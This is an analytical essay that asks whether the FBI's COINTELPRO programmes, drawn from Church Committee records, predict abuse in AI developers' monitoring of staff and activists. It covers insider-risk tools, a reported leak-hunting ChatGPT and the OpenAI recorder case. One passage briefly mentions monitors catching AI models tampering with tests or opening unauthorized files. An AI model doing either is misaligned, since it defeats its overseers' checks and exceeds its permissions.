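# Does COINTELPRO predict how an AI developer's internal monitoring could drift into abuse?

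## COINTELPRO, the Church Committee and the question for AI developers

COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was the name the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI, or the Bureau) gave to a set of secret programmes it ran against political groups inside the United States from 1956 to 1971. Counterintelligence ordinarily means protecting an organisation from spies and frustrating hostile intelligence services. The Bureau had used its methods against foreign agents in wartime, and then used them against Americans, starting with the Communist Party. Most of COINTELPRO was covert action, which means secret steps to change what people do or believe rather than to gather information about them.

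Companies that build advanced AI now monitor their staff for espionage and leaks, and their models for dangerous behaviour. They have reasons to, as the FBI did when it began COINTELPRO in 1956. Whether COINTELPRO predicts that this monitoring could drift into abuse depends partly on what happened at the FBI and partly on what "predict" means.

### The five programmes

The fullest official account is *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff study for the Church Committee, the Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies after the programmes had ended. The Bureau's field offices usually proposed actions, which headquarters then approved or refused. The study records 3,247 proposals and 2,370 approved actions, an approval rate of about 73 per cent. Approvals averaged about three a week over nearly fifteen years.

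Some of the actions were trivial, such as mailing reprints of *Reader's Digest* articles to college administrators. Others could wreck a person's life, as when agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, contacted employers to get people fired, or spread false claims that a member of a violent group was a police informer.

The Senate study gives separate counts for only two of the five programmes, with 1,388 approved actions against the Communist Party and 45 against the Socialist Workers Party, a small Trotskyist group. Counts for the other three are in a Justice Department report attached to Silberman's *COINTELPRO* (1974), a memorandum from the deputy attorney general to the White House press secretary. The years in the table come from the Senate study, and the counts come from the Justice Department report.

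| Programme | Years | Proposals | Approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party, USA | 1956–71 | 1,850 | 1,388 |
| Socialist Workers Party | 1961–69 | 72 | 46 |
| White Hate Groups (chiefly the Ku Klux Klan) | 1964–71 | 365 | 255 |
| Black Nationalist–Hate Groups | 1967–71 | 540 | 362 |
| New Left (student and anti-war groups) | 1968–71 | 381 | 289 |
| Total | | 3,208 | 2,340 |

The Justice Department's total is 30 lower than the Senate's, and the department dates the end of the Socialist Workers Party programme to 1970. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave a higher count than either, at 2,411 approvals. GAO's *Domestic Intelligence Operations* (1976) lists twelve programmes, five of them against foreign targets. The seven domestic programmes include one against Puerto Rican nationalists and "Operation Hoodwink", an attempt to set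 organised crime against the Communist Party.

All these totals should be read as minimums, because they count only what the Bureau filed under the COINTELPRO caption. The Bureau recorded some of its actions against Martin Luther King as investigation, although the Church Committee thought they could not be called investigative by any stretch of language. The Communist Party programme accounts for well over half of the approved actions, but that share is a poor measure of how much of the effort went into fighting Soviet influence, because the programme came to cover many people who were not Communists.

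Covert action was also small in scale compared with the surveillance that informed it. FBI headquarters alone had built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, or over 200 for each approved action, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the volume of its final report on domestic spying.

Burglars took papers from one of the Bureau's offices, and the press began to publish them. The Bureau closed the programmes on 27 April 1971, seven weeks after the burglary.

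### The Senate inquiry

The Church Committee takes its name from its chairman, Senator Frank Church of Idaho. The Senate voted 82 to 4 on 27 January 1975 to create it, with eleven members drawn from both parties. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the vote, its mandate was to establish whether any American intelligence or law enforcement agency had engaged in "illegal, improper, or unethical activities", as the press had alleged. The U.S. Senate Historical Office counts 126 meetings of the full committee, some 800 witnesses and 110,000 documents.

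The Church Committee's study of COINTELPRO is the first of thirteen staff reports in *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*, a 989-page volume that also has separate studies of the campaigns against King and the Black Panther Party. For the COINTELPRO study, staff reviewed more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents, deposed many of the agents involved and interviewed several of the targets.

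The Bureau's memoranda are strong evidence of what officials intended, because they wrote them expecting that nobody outside would learn the programmes existed. The memoranda are weaker evidence of what the actions achieved. Field offices reported results for only 22 per cent of approved actions, and headquarters had told them to give themselves the benefit of any doubt about whether an action had caused a result. The study also acknowledges that the examples it selected are a small percentage of the whole.

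The Church Committee called COINTELPRO "a sophisticated vigilante operation" aimed at stopping people from exercising their First Amendment rights of speech and association. It held that many of the techniques would have been intolerable in a democracy even if every target had been violent. The committee accepted that there were real threats, and it credited intelligence work with preventing bombings and foreign spying. Church opened a November 1975 hearing, printed in the committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975), by also faulting a long line of attorneys general, presidents and Congresses for giving the Bureau power without adequate guidance or control.

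The Justice Department had come to a milder view a year earlier. In the press material that Silberman circulated, the attorney general was to say that most of the activities were legitimate and the excesses isolated. One good reason to give the Senate's view more weight is that the department's lawyers worked from summaries prepared by the Bureau rather than directly from its files. The summaries left out who the targets were, and the lawyers could check only a sample of the summaries. Their committee also reasoned from percentages, calling the interference with rights "insubstantial" if only one action in a hundred was a poison-pen letter to a spouse. The Church Committee objected that the interference might be very substantial to the people who got the letters.

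### Monitoring at a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its most valuable secrets include its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and some staff need access to them for their work. So a developer has reason to run an insider-risk programme, a system for detecting and investigating staff who might steal, leak or sabotage. If confidential information turns up in a newspaper, the company may also open a leak inquiry to find out who passed it on. Both are counterintelligence in the ordinary sense, and both involve collecting information about named people.

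In model monitoring, the company records and reviews what an AI model does and writes, to catch dangerous or unauthorised behaviour such as tampering with a test or opening files it has no permission to open. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and monitors (people or other AI models) can read it. The FBI's treatment of dissidents is more relevant here than it first appears, because models work on instructions from people. A log of what a model did for an engineer also records what the engineer was doing, and someone could search it to find out.

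### Drift, or wrong from the start?

Mission drift is the gradual extension of a programme, its powers or its data to purposes or targets it was not set up for. The term implies that the programme began with defensible limits. A programme that was abusive by design did not drift, and it calls for a different remedy. A company worried about drift would want checks on expansion, such as requiring a new decision whenever investigators want to use old data for a new purpose. These checks do not fix a bad original design, which somebody has to refuse at the outset.

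The Church Committee concluded that intelligence programmes had drifted into abuse. Across the agencies it examined, it found "a consistent pattern" of programmes that began with limited goals, such as identifying foreign spies, and grew to cover the lawful activities of ordinary citizens. The FBI's programme against the Communist Party fits this pattern fairly well. The Bureau had evidence that the party had been involved in Soviet espionage until the late 1940s, and the programme targeted party members for its first few years before expanding to a wider group.

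Other facts fit less well. The methods were older than the programme. William Sullivan, who ran the Bureau's Domestic Intelligence Division in the 1960s, testified to the Church Committee that agents were already using tactics to "divide, confuse, weaken" organisations before 1956. He said this was "more sporadic" then and depended on the office. The 1956 memorandum proposing the programme also referred to earlier "harassment" by the field offices. That year, headquarters gave an existing practice a name and an approval procedure.

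The programme's first aims also went beyond catching spies to include inflaming the party's internal quarrel over Nikita Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin and preventing the party from taking over a broader socialist group through a merger. The Socialist Workers Party programme is harder still to describe as drift. When it opened in 1961, there was no evidence that the party had engaged in espionage, and the Bureau later conceded that the party had never engaged in organisational violence. That programme was out of bounds from its first day, so it looks like drift only when seen as a step in a longer series.

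How much the Bureau drifted therefore depends largely on the starting date. The Bureau traced its authority for domestic intelligence to statements by President Roosevelt in 1936, and GAO concluded that Roosevelt's concern had probably extended only to organisations with some connection to a foreign government. By that standard, the harassment of the early 1950s was already a departure. But the 1930s were not an innocent baseline either. At the November 1975 hearing, the Church Committee's chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, read out a 1938 text on expanding intelligence work. It urged "the utmost degree of secrecy" and advised against asking Congress for special legislation because that would draw attention to the work.

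"Drift" still describes how the Bureau's choice of targets changed, but it describes the methods poorly because agents were already using them before the first programme existed. A review of an AI developer's monitoring may therefore need to start earlier than the date on its written policy, since what investigators were doing informally before then matters as much as the policy.

### Three meanings of "predict"

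The argument about AI developers has to be built from the Bureau's record and the companies' own monitoring. The word "predict" covers three questions, which the argument also has to keep separate.

*Are the same causes present?* The Church Committee offered several causes for COINTELPRO. The Bureau had already collected information that showed where its targets were vulnerable. People inside and outside the Bureau believed it could handle any problem. Its officials felt strong pressure to do something and were frustrated with ordinary law enforcement, particularly after court rulings made Communists harder to prosecute. Empire building may also have played some part. One could check whether each of these causes is present at an AI developer, but the list needs some caution because much of it comes from Bureau witnesses explaining their own conduct, and "we were under pressure" is a flattering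 explanation. Many organisations also hold sensitive files and feel pressure without running a campaign against anybody.

*Are the same outcomes possible?* This depends on the developer's powers, which are weaker than the Bureau's in some ways and stronger in others. The Bureau could tip off the police to have a target arrested, or use the tax authorities to have a professor audited. An AI developer has no such influence over the police or tax authorities. But it can dismiss people, cut off their access, sue them or brief a journalist against them, and the First Amendment restrains only government, not private employers. Possibility is the easiest part of the argument to show, but it supports the prediction least, because almost any employer could misuse its staff's email.

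*How likely are they?* A single case is weakest on this question. Suppose that some share *p* of all internal monitoring programmes end in serious abuse. If people study COINTELPRO because it ended in abuse, the case they study is certain to show abuse, whether *p* is 1 per cent or 90 per cent. It therefore cannot be used to estimate *p*, though it can show how abuse came about, which is more useful.

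COINTELPRO's five programmes are far from independent trials, because all five answered to the same director, J. Edgar Hoover, and the later ones copied the first. Counting them separately therefore adds little to an estimate of how likely monitoring is to drift into abuse, although they did vary somewhat. The Church Committee found that the programme against white hate groups kept, with few exceptions, to the groups it had named at the outset, while the other four spread. Estimating the likelihood requires evidence from monitoring programmes at other institutions, including those that stayed within their limits and gave no Senate committee cause to investigate.

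## What a developer records about its staff, and which threats it faces

The FBI's covert actions drew on files it had already compiled, so a comparison with AI developers should start with the records those companies keep. Developers disclose little about how they monitor their staff, and most of what outsiders know comes from job advertisements, press reports and one criminal case.

### From a log entry to a dismissal

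An insider-risk programme relies largely on records a company would keep anyway. Its computers log who signed in, which files they opened and where they copied them. Its chat and email systems store staff messages, and its cameras film the corridors. Electronic doors can log who came through and when. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has fitted fingerprint scanners around its offices. The newest records are the prompts staff type into AI tools at work and logs of what the models then did. Prompts can be unusually revealing because people often explain what they are trying to do.

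Software then sifts the records. The fullest description of this stage is in Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site that goes through job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies want investigators who can use three kinds of tool:

- A central log system (SIEM, for "security information and event management") gathers security logs from across the company, so that an investigator can search them all with one query.
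- Data-loss prevention software (DLP) raises an alert when sensitive material seems to be leaving the company, for instance when someone copies a confidential file to a personal account.
- Behaviour analytics software (UEBA, for "user and entity behaviour analytics") flags people who suddenly depart from their usual pattern, such as an engineer who starts downloading ten times as much as before.

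People decide what these tools look for. OpenAI's advertisement *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* describes a job building automated detection and tuning its rules. An engineer can write a rule that flags emails to journalists as easily as one that flags large transfers to a personal drive.

Investigators follow up alerts, and sometimes start work before there is one. OpenAI wants its senior global security investigators to look for threats before they cause an incident, using logs, device forensics, access records, public information and interviews. They work with the personnel, legal and IT departments, and with the police if necessary. Anthropic's internal-risk investigators handle technical alerts and run whole investigations themselves. They also look into whether outsiders are targeting staff, and hold "sensitive interviews" with employees and people connected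 to them. Anthropic expects them to use its own model, Claude, to work faster.

Many alerts presumably end there because someone finds a harmless explanation. The others can lead to an interview, a dismissal or a referral to the police. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed an engineer and referred him to the FBI, and it separately dismissed three safety researchers after a leak inquiry. The company can use the same logs, tools and investigators to look for either a foreign agent or the source of a news story.

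### A version of ChatGPT that looks for leakers

In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had a tool for finding the sources of leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' emails and Slack messages. The model looks for files and chat channels that contain the published information, then lists the people who had access to them as possible sources of the leak.

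The evidence for this is thin. The Information relied on one person familiar with the matter. It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever caught anyone this way, or what makes the version special. OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal data-analysis agent that could draw on Slack messages and Google Docs, and The Decoder suggests that a similar tool could be used for this.

If the report is right, the tool only produces a list of people who could have leaked. If 300 employees could open a document and one of them passed it to a reporter, the list would contain 299 innocent people, and the obvious way to shorten it would be to read more of the employees' messages.

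The tool is also of little use against spies, because it works only when a journalist has printed something, and spies do not usually publish what they steal. A company is entitled to protect its secrets from the press as well as from foreign governments, and a published detail may help a rival. But finding a newspaper's source is a different purpose from counterintelligence against a hostile state, and the threat of espionage does not justify it.

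The low cost of searching messages with a model may matter more than the model's accuracy. When a company had to pay people to read thousands of messages to trace a leak, it had a reason to do so only for serious leaks. A model can read the same messages for very little money, so cost no longer does much to limit how often the security team looks.

### The people doing the watching

Both companies have been recruiting investigators quickly. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Huxiu attributes the same three figures to Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, and adds that OpenAI's recruitment for such jobs rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026. These figures are for yearly recruitment, so they don't show the size of either team.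 Some of the increase will also reflect the companies' overall growth.

The jobs have also become more senior. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000 a year. Its current advertisement for a senior investigator requires eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and offers a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000.

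People with that background mostly come from intelligence and law enforcement. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

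This is easy to overstate. Anyone who joined the Bureau in the past few decades trained under rules written after the Church Committee reported, and may know more about the limits on investigating people than a software engineer does. But former agents also have contacts in government, which probably makes it easier for a company to pass a case to the authorities.

### The recorder in the conference room

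Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, with secretly recording conversations at OpenAI. He has pleaded not guilty and has not been convicted. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, and OpenAI determined it had been there for about two days.

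The evidence against him consists largely of workplace records. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, goes through the affidavit that an FBI agent filed with the court:

- About six weeks before the recorder went in, Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's internal AI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people, and where outside partners usually met.
- The conference room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the offices filmed him near it on ten days in September. He had no authority to use the room.
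- OpenAI then put a camera in the room. On 5 October it filmed him checking behind the television.
- The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room. They found his wallet, his identification and a second recording board.

The affidavit also describes prompts about building an audio recorder, sent from a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife, whom prosecutors have not charged. Published accounts differ on how many times he appeared near the room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the number as half a dozen.

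OpenAI told the Associated Press that it used its own models to work out where the device came from and which employee had planted it. The company reported the matter to the FBI and dismissed the employee, and agents arrested him on 9 October.

The case is narrower than early publicity suggested. OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files on the recorder's memory card, so nobody has shown that the device captured a conversation. The company found no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. He faces one count under the Wiretap Act, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, and no espionage charge.

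Prosecutors have pointed to Alfozan's links with Saudi Arabia. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he often spoke to a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted to hire him for an AI startup there. According to a court filing cited in the story, he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to the country. Forlini (2026), in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, reports that his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said that his one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia was prepaid.

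Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, but on 24 November he ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. He explained, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

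Officials had used much stronger language in October. In the Justice Department's announcement, FBI Director Kash Patel said the Bureau regarded protecting American "super intelligence" technology as "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". The US attorney in San Francisco called the case a matter of national security. More evidence may come, and prosecutors often begin with the charge they can prove most easily. But the government described a foreign threat weeks before a judge found that it had not shown one. A developer that hears this from the FBI will feel some pressure to treat its own staff problems as foreign threats.

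### How strong the evidence of a threat is

If the allegations are true, one employee got a recorder into the room where OpenAI's leaders met government officials. The companies have other good reasons to worry. Before its shares were listed in November 2026, Anthropic said in its filing with the US financial regulator that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities, and that it expected more to try. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its employees. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and stole details of the company's technology, though not from the systems where it builds and stores its models.

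Detection software has trouble with some of these threats. Exabeam, a security company that unwittingly hired someone affiliated with North Korea, described the problem in an interview with TechRadar. Behaviour software looks for changes from a person's normal behaviour, but an impostor who is hostile from the first day has no innocent behaviour to compare against. When a foreign service recruits an existing employee, most of the suspicious behaviour happens on outside platforms that the employer never sees. Exabeam has an interest in the subject because it sells security software, but here it is describing a weakness in a common type of product.

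The recorder case is better evidence for searching records after an incident than for screening everyone in advance. Public accounts say OpenAI's staff found the device and don't mention an automated alert. Fortune asked OpenAI whether it had known about Alfozan's prompts beforehand, but the company had not answered when Gioino's article appeared. The recorder gave staff a room and an approximate date, which greatly narrowed the search.

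A company can also protect secrets by giving fewer people access to them. The people who spoke to Reuters said that OpenAI employees had complained about loose security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate, restricted repositories, and that its main repository does not contain model weights. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that outside researchers responded to the recorder case by calling for tighter controls on what employees can access.

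Tighter access controls slow research, which is a serious drawback for companies racing each other. But a locked repository protects the code without anyone studying how each engineer behaves. A developer that leaves its secrets widely available has to compensate by watching more people more closely.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, two of whom are stealing secrets. Its software flags 90 per cent of offenders and 1 per cent of innocent people. These numbers are invented.

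| | Staff | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Innocent people | 4,998 | about 50 | about 4,948 |
| Total | 5,000 | about 52 | about 4,948 |

The software flags about 50 innocent people and fewer than two offenders. The chance that a flagged person is an offender is 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 49.98), or about 3.5 per cent. This is surprisingly low for a detector that sounds accurate, but offenders are so rare that 90 per cent of them is far fewer people than 1 per cent of everyone else.

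Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more offenders. If the software caught both offenders every time, the chance that a flag is right would rise only to 3.8 per cent. If it instead wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, rather than one in a hundred, the chance would rise to about 26 per cent. For a flag to be right half the time, the software could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 2,800.

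Repeating the check would also flag more innocent people. If the company ran it every month and the errors fell at random, it would flag about 570 innocent people at least once in a year. In practice the errors would not be random. People who work at odd hours, move between teams or talk a lot to outsiders would probably set off the software repeatedly. The company would then flag fewer people but build up a longer record on each.

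A security manager could reasonably reply that a flag is only a reason to look. If an investigator can clear most of the 50 in a few minutes each, the checks are a small burden to accept for stopping someone from stealing the weights of a frontier model. Whether the burden stays small depends on how the investigator clears people and what happens to the notes.

### What files on innocent people make possible

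Investigators need information to clear someone. To clear a flagged engineer, an investigator might read her messages, check where she went in the building and ask her manager about her. She could then have a longer file than a colleague the software never flagged, even though she has done nothing wrong. The file may also contain things unrelated to espionage, such as a job application to a rival, an illness or a complaint about her boss.

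The company can later use the file for a purpose it wasn't opened for. A manager who wanted to get rid of a critic could search her file for violations of the data-handling rules. Most people who work with confidential material for years will have broken a minor rule at some point, so a long enough file will often contain a violation, and firing her for it would look like ordinary enforcement. Nobody would need to have planned this when the file was opened. The Bureau likewise found its targets' weak points in files it already held.

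Some security advisers want companies to collect more. The chief security officer of Verkada, a security company, told reporters that firms whose work touches on national security should look into recruits' finances, social lives and social media, give them lie-detector tests where necessary, and keep checking their finances after they join. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets its staff strictly, but there is no public evidence that it or OpenAI goes this far. The advice has a sound basis, since foreign intelligence services look for people with debts or secrets, but someone inside the company could use the same information to put pressure on an employee.

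Outsiders could also use these files. Cathedral, a security start-up taking part in Anthropic's programme for finding security flaws, attacked the outside software that Anthropic uses for personnel, customer records and IT. In less than 12 hours, its AI agent reached meeting notes, salaries and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said that only limited systems were involved and that Cathedral had not reached model weights or code. An intelligence service that obtained files on employees' debts and private troubles would have a list of people to approach. Keeping a large collection of such files therefore adds to the danger that the insider-risk programme is meant to reduce.

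Deleting records sooner would limit all of these uses, but it could also destroy evidence. Alfozan's alleged questions about meeting rooms were about six weeks old when staff found the recorder, and a company that deleted its prompts after 30 days would have lost them. As a compromise, a company could keep the raw logs for longer, restrict who can search them, and delete the investigator's file on a person once it has cleared them. It could then still search the logs after an incident without keeping a file on each of the 50 people its software had wrongly flagged.

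## How the list of targets grew, and whether a company's could

Frontier developers watch some people outside the company as well as their own staff. Anthropic's security team follows protests, and the company has advertised a job investigating threats that include "activism". COINTELPRO is a closer precedent for watching outsiders than for monitoring employees, because the Bureau's targets were political groups. The program started in 1956 with the members of one party, and by 1968 it was acting against students over a rude sign.

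### From party members to four-letter words

Until 1960 the Bureau aimed its Communist Party programme at party members. In March of that year, headquarters told field offices to do more to stop Communists from infiltrating other organisations, which ranged from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to a local scout troop. Agents were supposed to target the alleged Communist in the group, but they increasingly targeted the group too. Church Committee staff saw this order as "the beginning of the slide". The Bureau moved on to people it thought were under Communist influence, and then to "fellow travelers", who shared views with Communists, such as support for school integration.

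By 1964 the Bureau didn't require even that much of a link. It acted at least three times against a civil rights leader because it had no "substantial evidence that he is anti-communist", although it had no direct evidence that he was a Communist. The Church Committee found that headquarters used almost the same words about an adviser to Martin Luther King. The New York office had concluded that he did not sympathise with the party, but headquarters told it to keep investigating him. Few people leave substantial evidence of opposing Communism, so almost anyone could have failed this test.

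The programme against Black Nationalist "Hate Groups" followed the riots of summer 1967. Its first list of targets included King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which was nonviolent. George Moore, who ran the section responsible, told the committee that the Conference was already under investigation for Communist infiltration, and that "this is something the section inherited". The agent who drew up the next list, in March 1968, objected to including the Conference and was overruled.

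The last programme, against the New Left, began in 1968. Its supervisor could describe the New Left only as "more or less an attitude". The targets included all of Antioch College, a committee of academics who debated foreign policy, and two students in a dispute over a censored campus newspaper. One had carried a sign with an obscenity on it at a demonstration, and the other had written to the paper defending the demonstration. Officials noted that the demonstration did not seem to be inspired by the New Left, but they targeted the students anyway because it showed "obvious disregard for decency and established morality".

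Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide who had coordinated a 1970 plan for more domestic spying, later warned that such work could start with bombers, go on to "the kid with a picket sign", and end with someone whose bumper sticker backed the other candidate. The Bureau's memoranda and its officials' testimony show that he was right about the direction, and they also show how the list of targets kept growing.

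### Labels that nobody defined

Presidents from Roosevelt to Kennedy told the FBI to investigate "subversive" activity without defining it, and the Bureau's own labels were just as vague. In practice, the Bureau used race in place of a definition of "black nationalist". The supervisor of its Black Nationalist programme testified that it covered many organisations "that you might not today characterize as black nationalist" but which were "primarily black".

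Writing down a definition did not always limit whom the Bureau targeted, because a definition limits an investigator only if it clearly leaves people out. In August 1967 a member of the national commission on the riots asked the Bureau how many militants there were. The Bureau responded by setting up an index of "rabble rousers", whom it eventually defined as people who try to arouse others to violence by appealing to their emotions or prejudices. The definition ended with the words "a demagogue", a term broad enough to cover many elected politicians.

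Of the COINTELPRO programmes, only White Hate mostly kept to its original targets. Headquarters named 17 Klan organisations and nine other groups, and asked agents to pay special attention to the few members who used violence. One of the rare additions was the Minutemen, after the Bureau learned that members were stockpiling weapons. The Black Nationalist programme also started with named groups, but headquarters did not intend its list to exclude others that field offices knew about, so the list did little to limit whom those offices could target.

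The difference has other possible explanations. The Bureau credited its informants, who gave it a good idea of who was in the Klan. Agents' sympathies may also have mattered. The committee concluded that agents saw themselves as "guardians of the status quo", and respectable conservative groups posed little threat to it. One well-contained programme is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

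### Shrinking the group to shrink the violence

Every Bureau witness who gave a deposition to the committee's staff said the aim of his programme was to prevent violence. Few of the actions targeted a particular planned crime. Agents tried instead to stop people from joining or staying in groups that might become violent. "If we could curb the organization, we could curb the action," the head of the COINTELPRO unit explained.

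The trouble with this argument is that it applies to any group. If a group has *N* members and each has a probability *r* of committing a violent act in a given year, the expected number of violent members is *N* × *r*, so reducing *N* reduces that number however small *r* is. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people where one in 5,000 will turn violent, driving out half the members at random would remove, on average, one violent person and 4,999 harmless ones. The argument also assumes that the violent person becomes peaceful after leaving.

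Officials also targeted groups and people who had not been violent but might become so. Moore testified that the Nation of Islam, a Black religious movement, was not violent as an organisation and that its leader had kept members off the streets during the riots. The Bureau targeted the group because "they did represent a potential". It also targeted King, partly because he might one day give up nonviolence.

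Peaceful behaviour could even count against a group. The New Left supervisor said that the Bureau disrupted nonviolent antiwar groups because violent ones could exploit their respectability. Preventing groups from gaining "respectability" was a stated goal of the Black Nationalist programme. These groups therefore could not clear themselves by remaining peaceful.

The committee accepted that preventing violence is a proper aim, and there was real violence to prevent. Moore pointed to bombings and murdered policemen, but acknowledged that nobody could measure how many lives the programmes had saved. The Bureau therefore had no result that would have shown it should stop.

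### A division that kept finding work

The Communist Party shrank throughout the 1960s. Sullivan of the Domestic Intelligence Division testified that when membership fell below a certain figure, Hoover classified the numbers. He believed Hoover was protecting the Bureau's budget. The division took over work on the Klan in 1964 and on black nationalist groups in 1967, and the section that had worked on the Old Left gradually turned to the New Left.

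The Bureau also kept old investigations open. It began investigating the NAACP in 1941, after 15 black mess attendants protested against discrimination in the navy. It soon found that the organisation opposed Communism and never found evidence to the contrary, but it continued the investigation for at least 25 years.

The evidence that the division went looking for work is weaker than the evidence for the other two causes. The committee said only that some empire building "may have been at work", and Sullivan was guessing at Hoover's motive. Some officials opposed taking on the Klan because they thought it would distract the division from its main job.

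Much of the demand for new targets came from outside the Bureau. The government wanted something done about the murders of civil rights workers in 1964 and the riots in 1967. The CIA faced similar pressure over Operation CHAOS, its search for foreign influence on American protest. It repeatedly reported finding very little, but Presidents Johnson and Nixon kept pressing it to look harder, and it expanded the search. Spare staff made it easier for the Bureau to agree when someone demanded action, but were probably not the reason it took on new targets.

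### What Anthropic is reported to be doing

Boguslaw's (2026) article in the US political magazine The American Prospect, *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, draws on job advertisements, a podcast and earlier press reports.

A job advertised in August 2026 was for an intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats to the company. The examples of threats were "geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism, nation-state targeting of the AI sector" and new security trends. The job includes researching particular "actors" in depth, using public sources.

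In the podcast, an Anthropic security manager described an executive's trip to a city where activists were planning a protest. The organisers moved the protest forward, and Samdesk, a company that sells alerts about such events, gave Anthropic about an hour's warning. Anthropic sent the executive by another route to a service entrance at the hotel.

Anthropic also tracks individuals. It told The Wall Street Journal in July that it follows "concerning behavior" through a "person-of-interest process" to "catch escalation patterns early". The Journal reported that Anthropic's security team was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to the police.

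Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect, so this account of its side relies on what it told others. The process is meant to identify people who may become violent, and the Journal's finding suggests that it sometimes identifies the right ones. Judging how well it works would also require knowing how many people Anthropic tracked who never became violent, which the company has not published.

### The threats are real

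In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate on fire. According to AP's *Police arrest a suspect in a Molotov attack* (2026), police detained a 20-year-old suspect less than an hour later at a business where a man had threatened to burn down the building. OpenAI confirmed that the threats were made at its headquarters. The suspect was carrying a paper that opposed AI and its executives and discussed "our impending extinction", according to court documents cited in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty.

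Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee through the doors at Anthropic and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed". He said he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. The Journal's July report, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), also describes a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name. That same month, he allegedly threatened online to skin its employees' children.

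OpenAI once told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of an alleged threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group. According to an internal message quoted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, he had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been to the company's offices before.

A company that ignored all this would fail its staff. But the Bureau's fears about the Klan and bombings were also well founded, so a real threat does not determine how far the monitoring should go.

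### Whether the same causes are present

Boguslaw's evidence doesn't fully support his headline. He calls Anthropic's approach "pre-crime", a term Common Dreams also used in its headline, *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026). But nothing in his article shows the company disrupting a protest or opening a file on someone purely for their opinions. Moving a car leaves the protesters free to march, chant and talk to reporters. The company needed to know the time and place of the protest, but not anyone's name.

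The undefined label is the easiest of the three causes to find. "Activism" could mean breaking into an office, handing out leaflets or proposing a shareholder resolution, and the advertisement does not narrow the term. A job advertisement is not a policy, and Anthropic may have narrower rules that it has not published. It may also have copied the word from standard corporate-security language without much thought. But applicants learn from the advertisement that activism is something to investigate, and an employee who wanted to study a peaceful campaign group could point to the job description to justify it.

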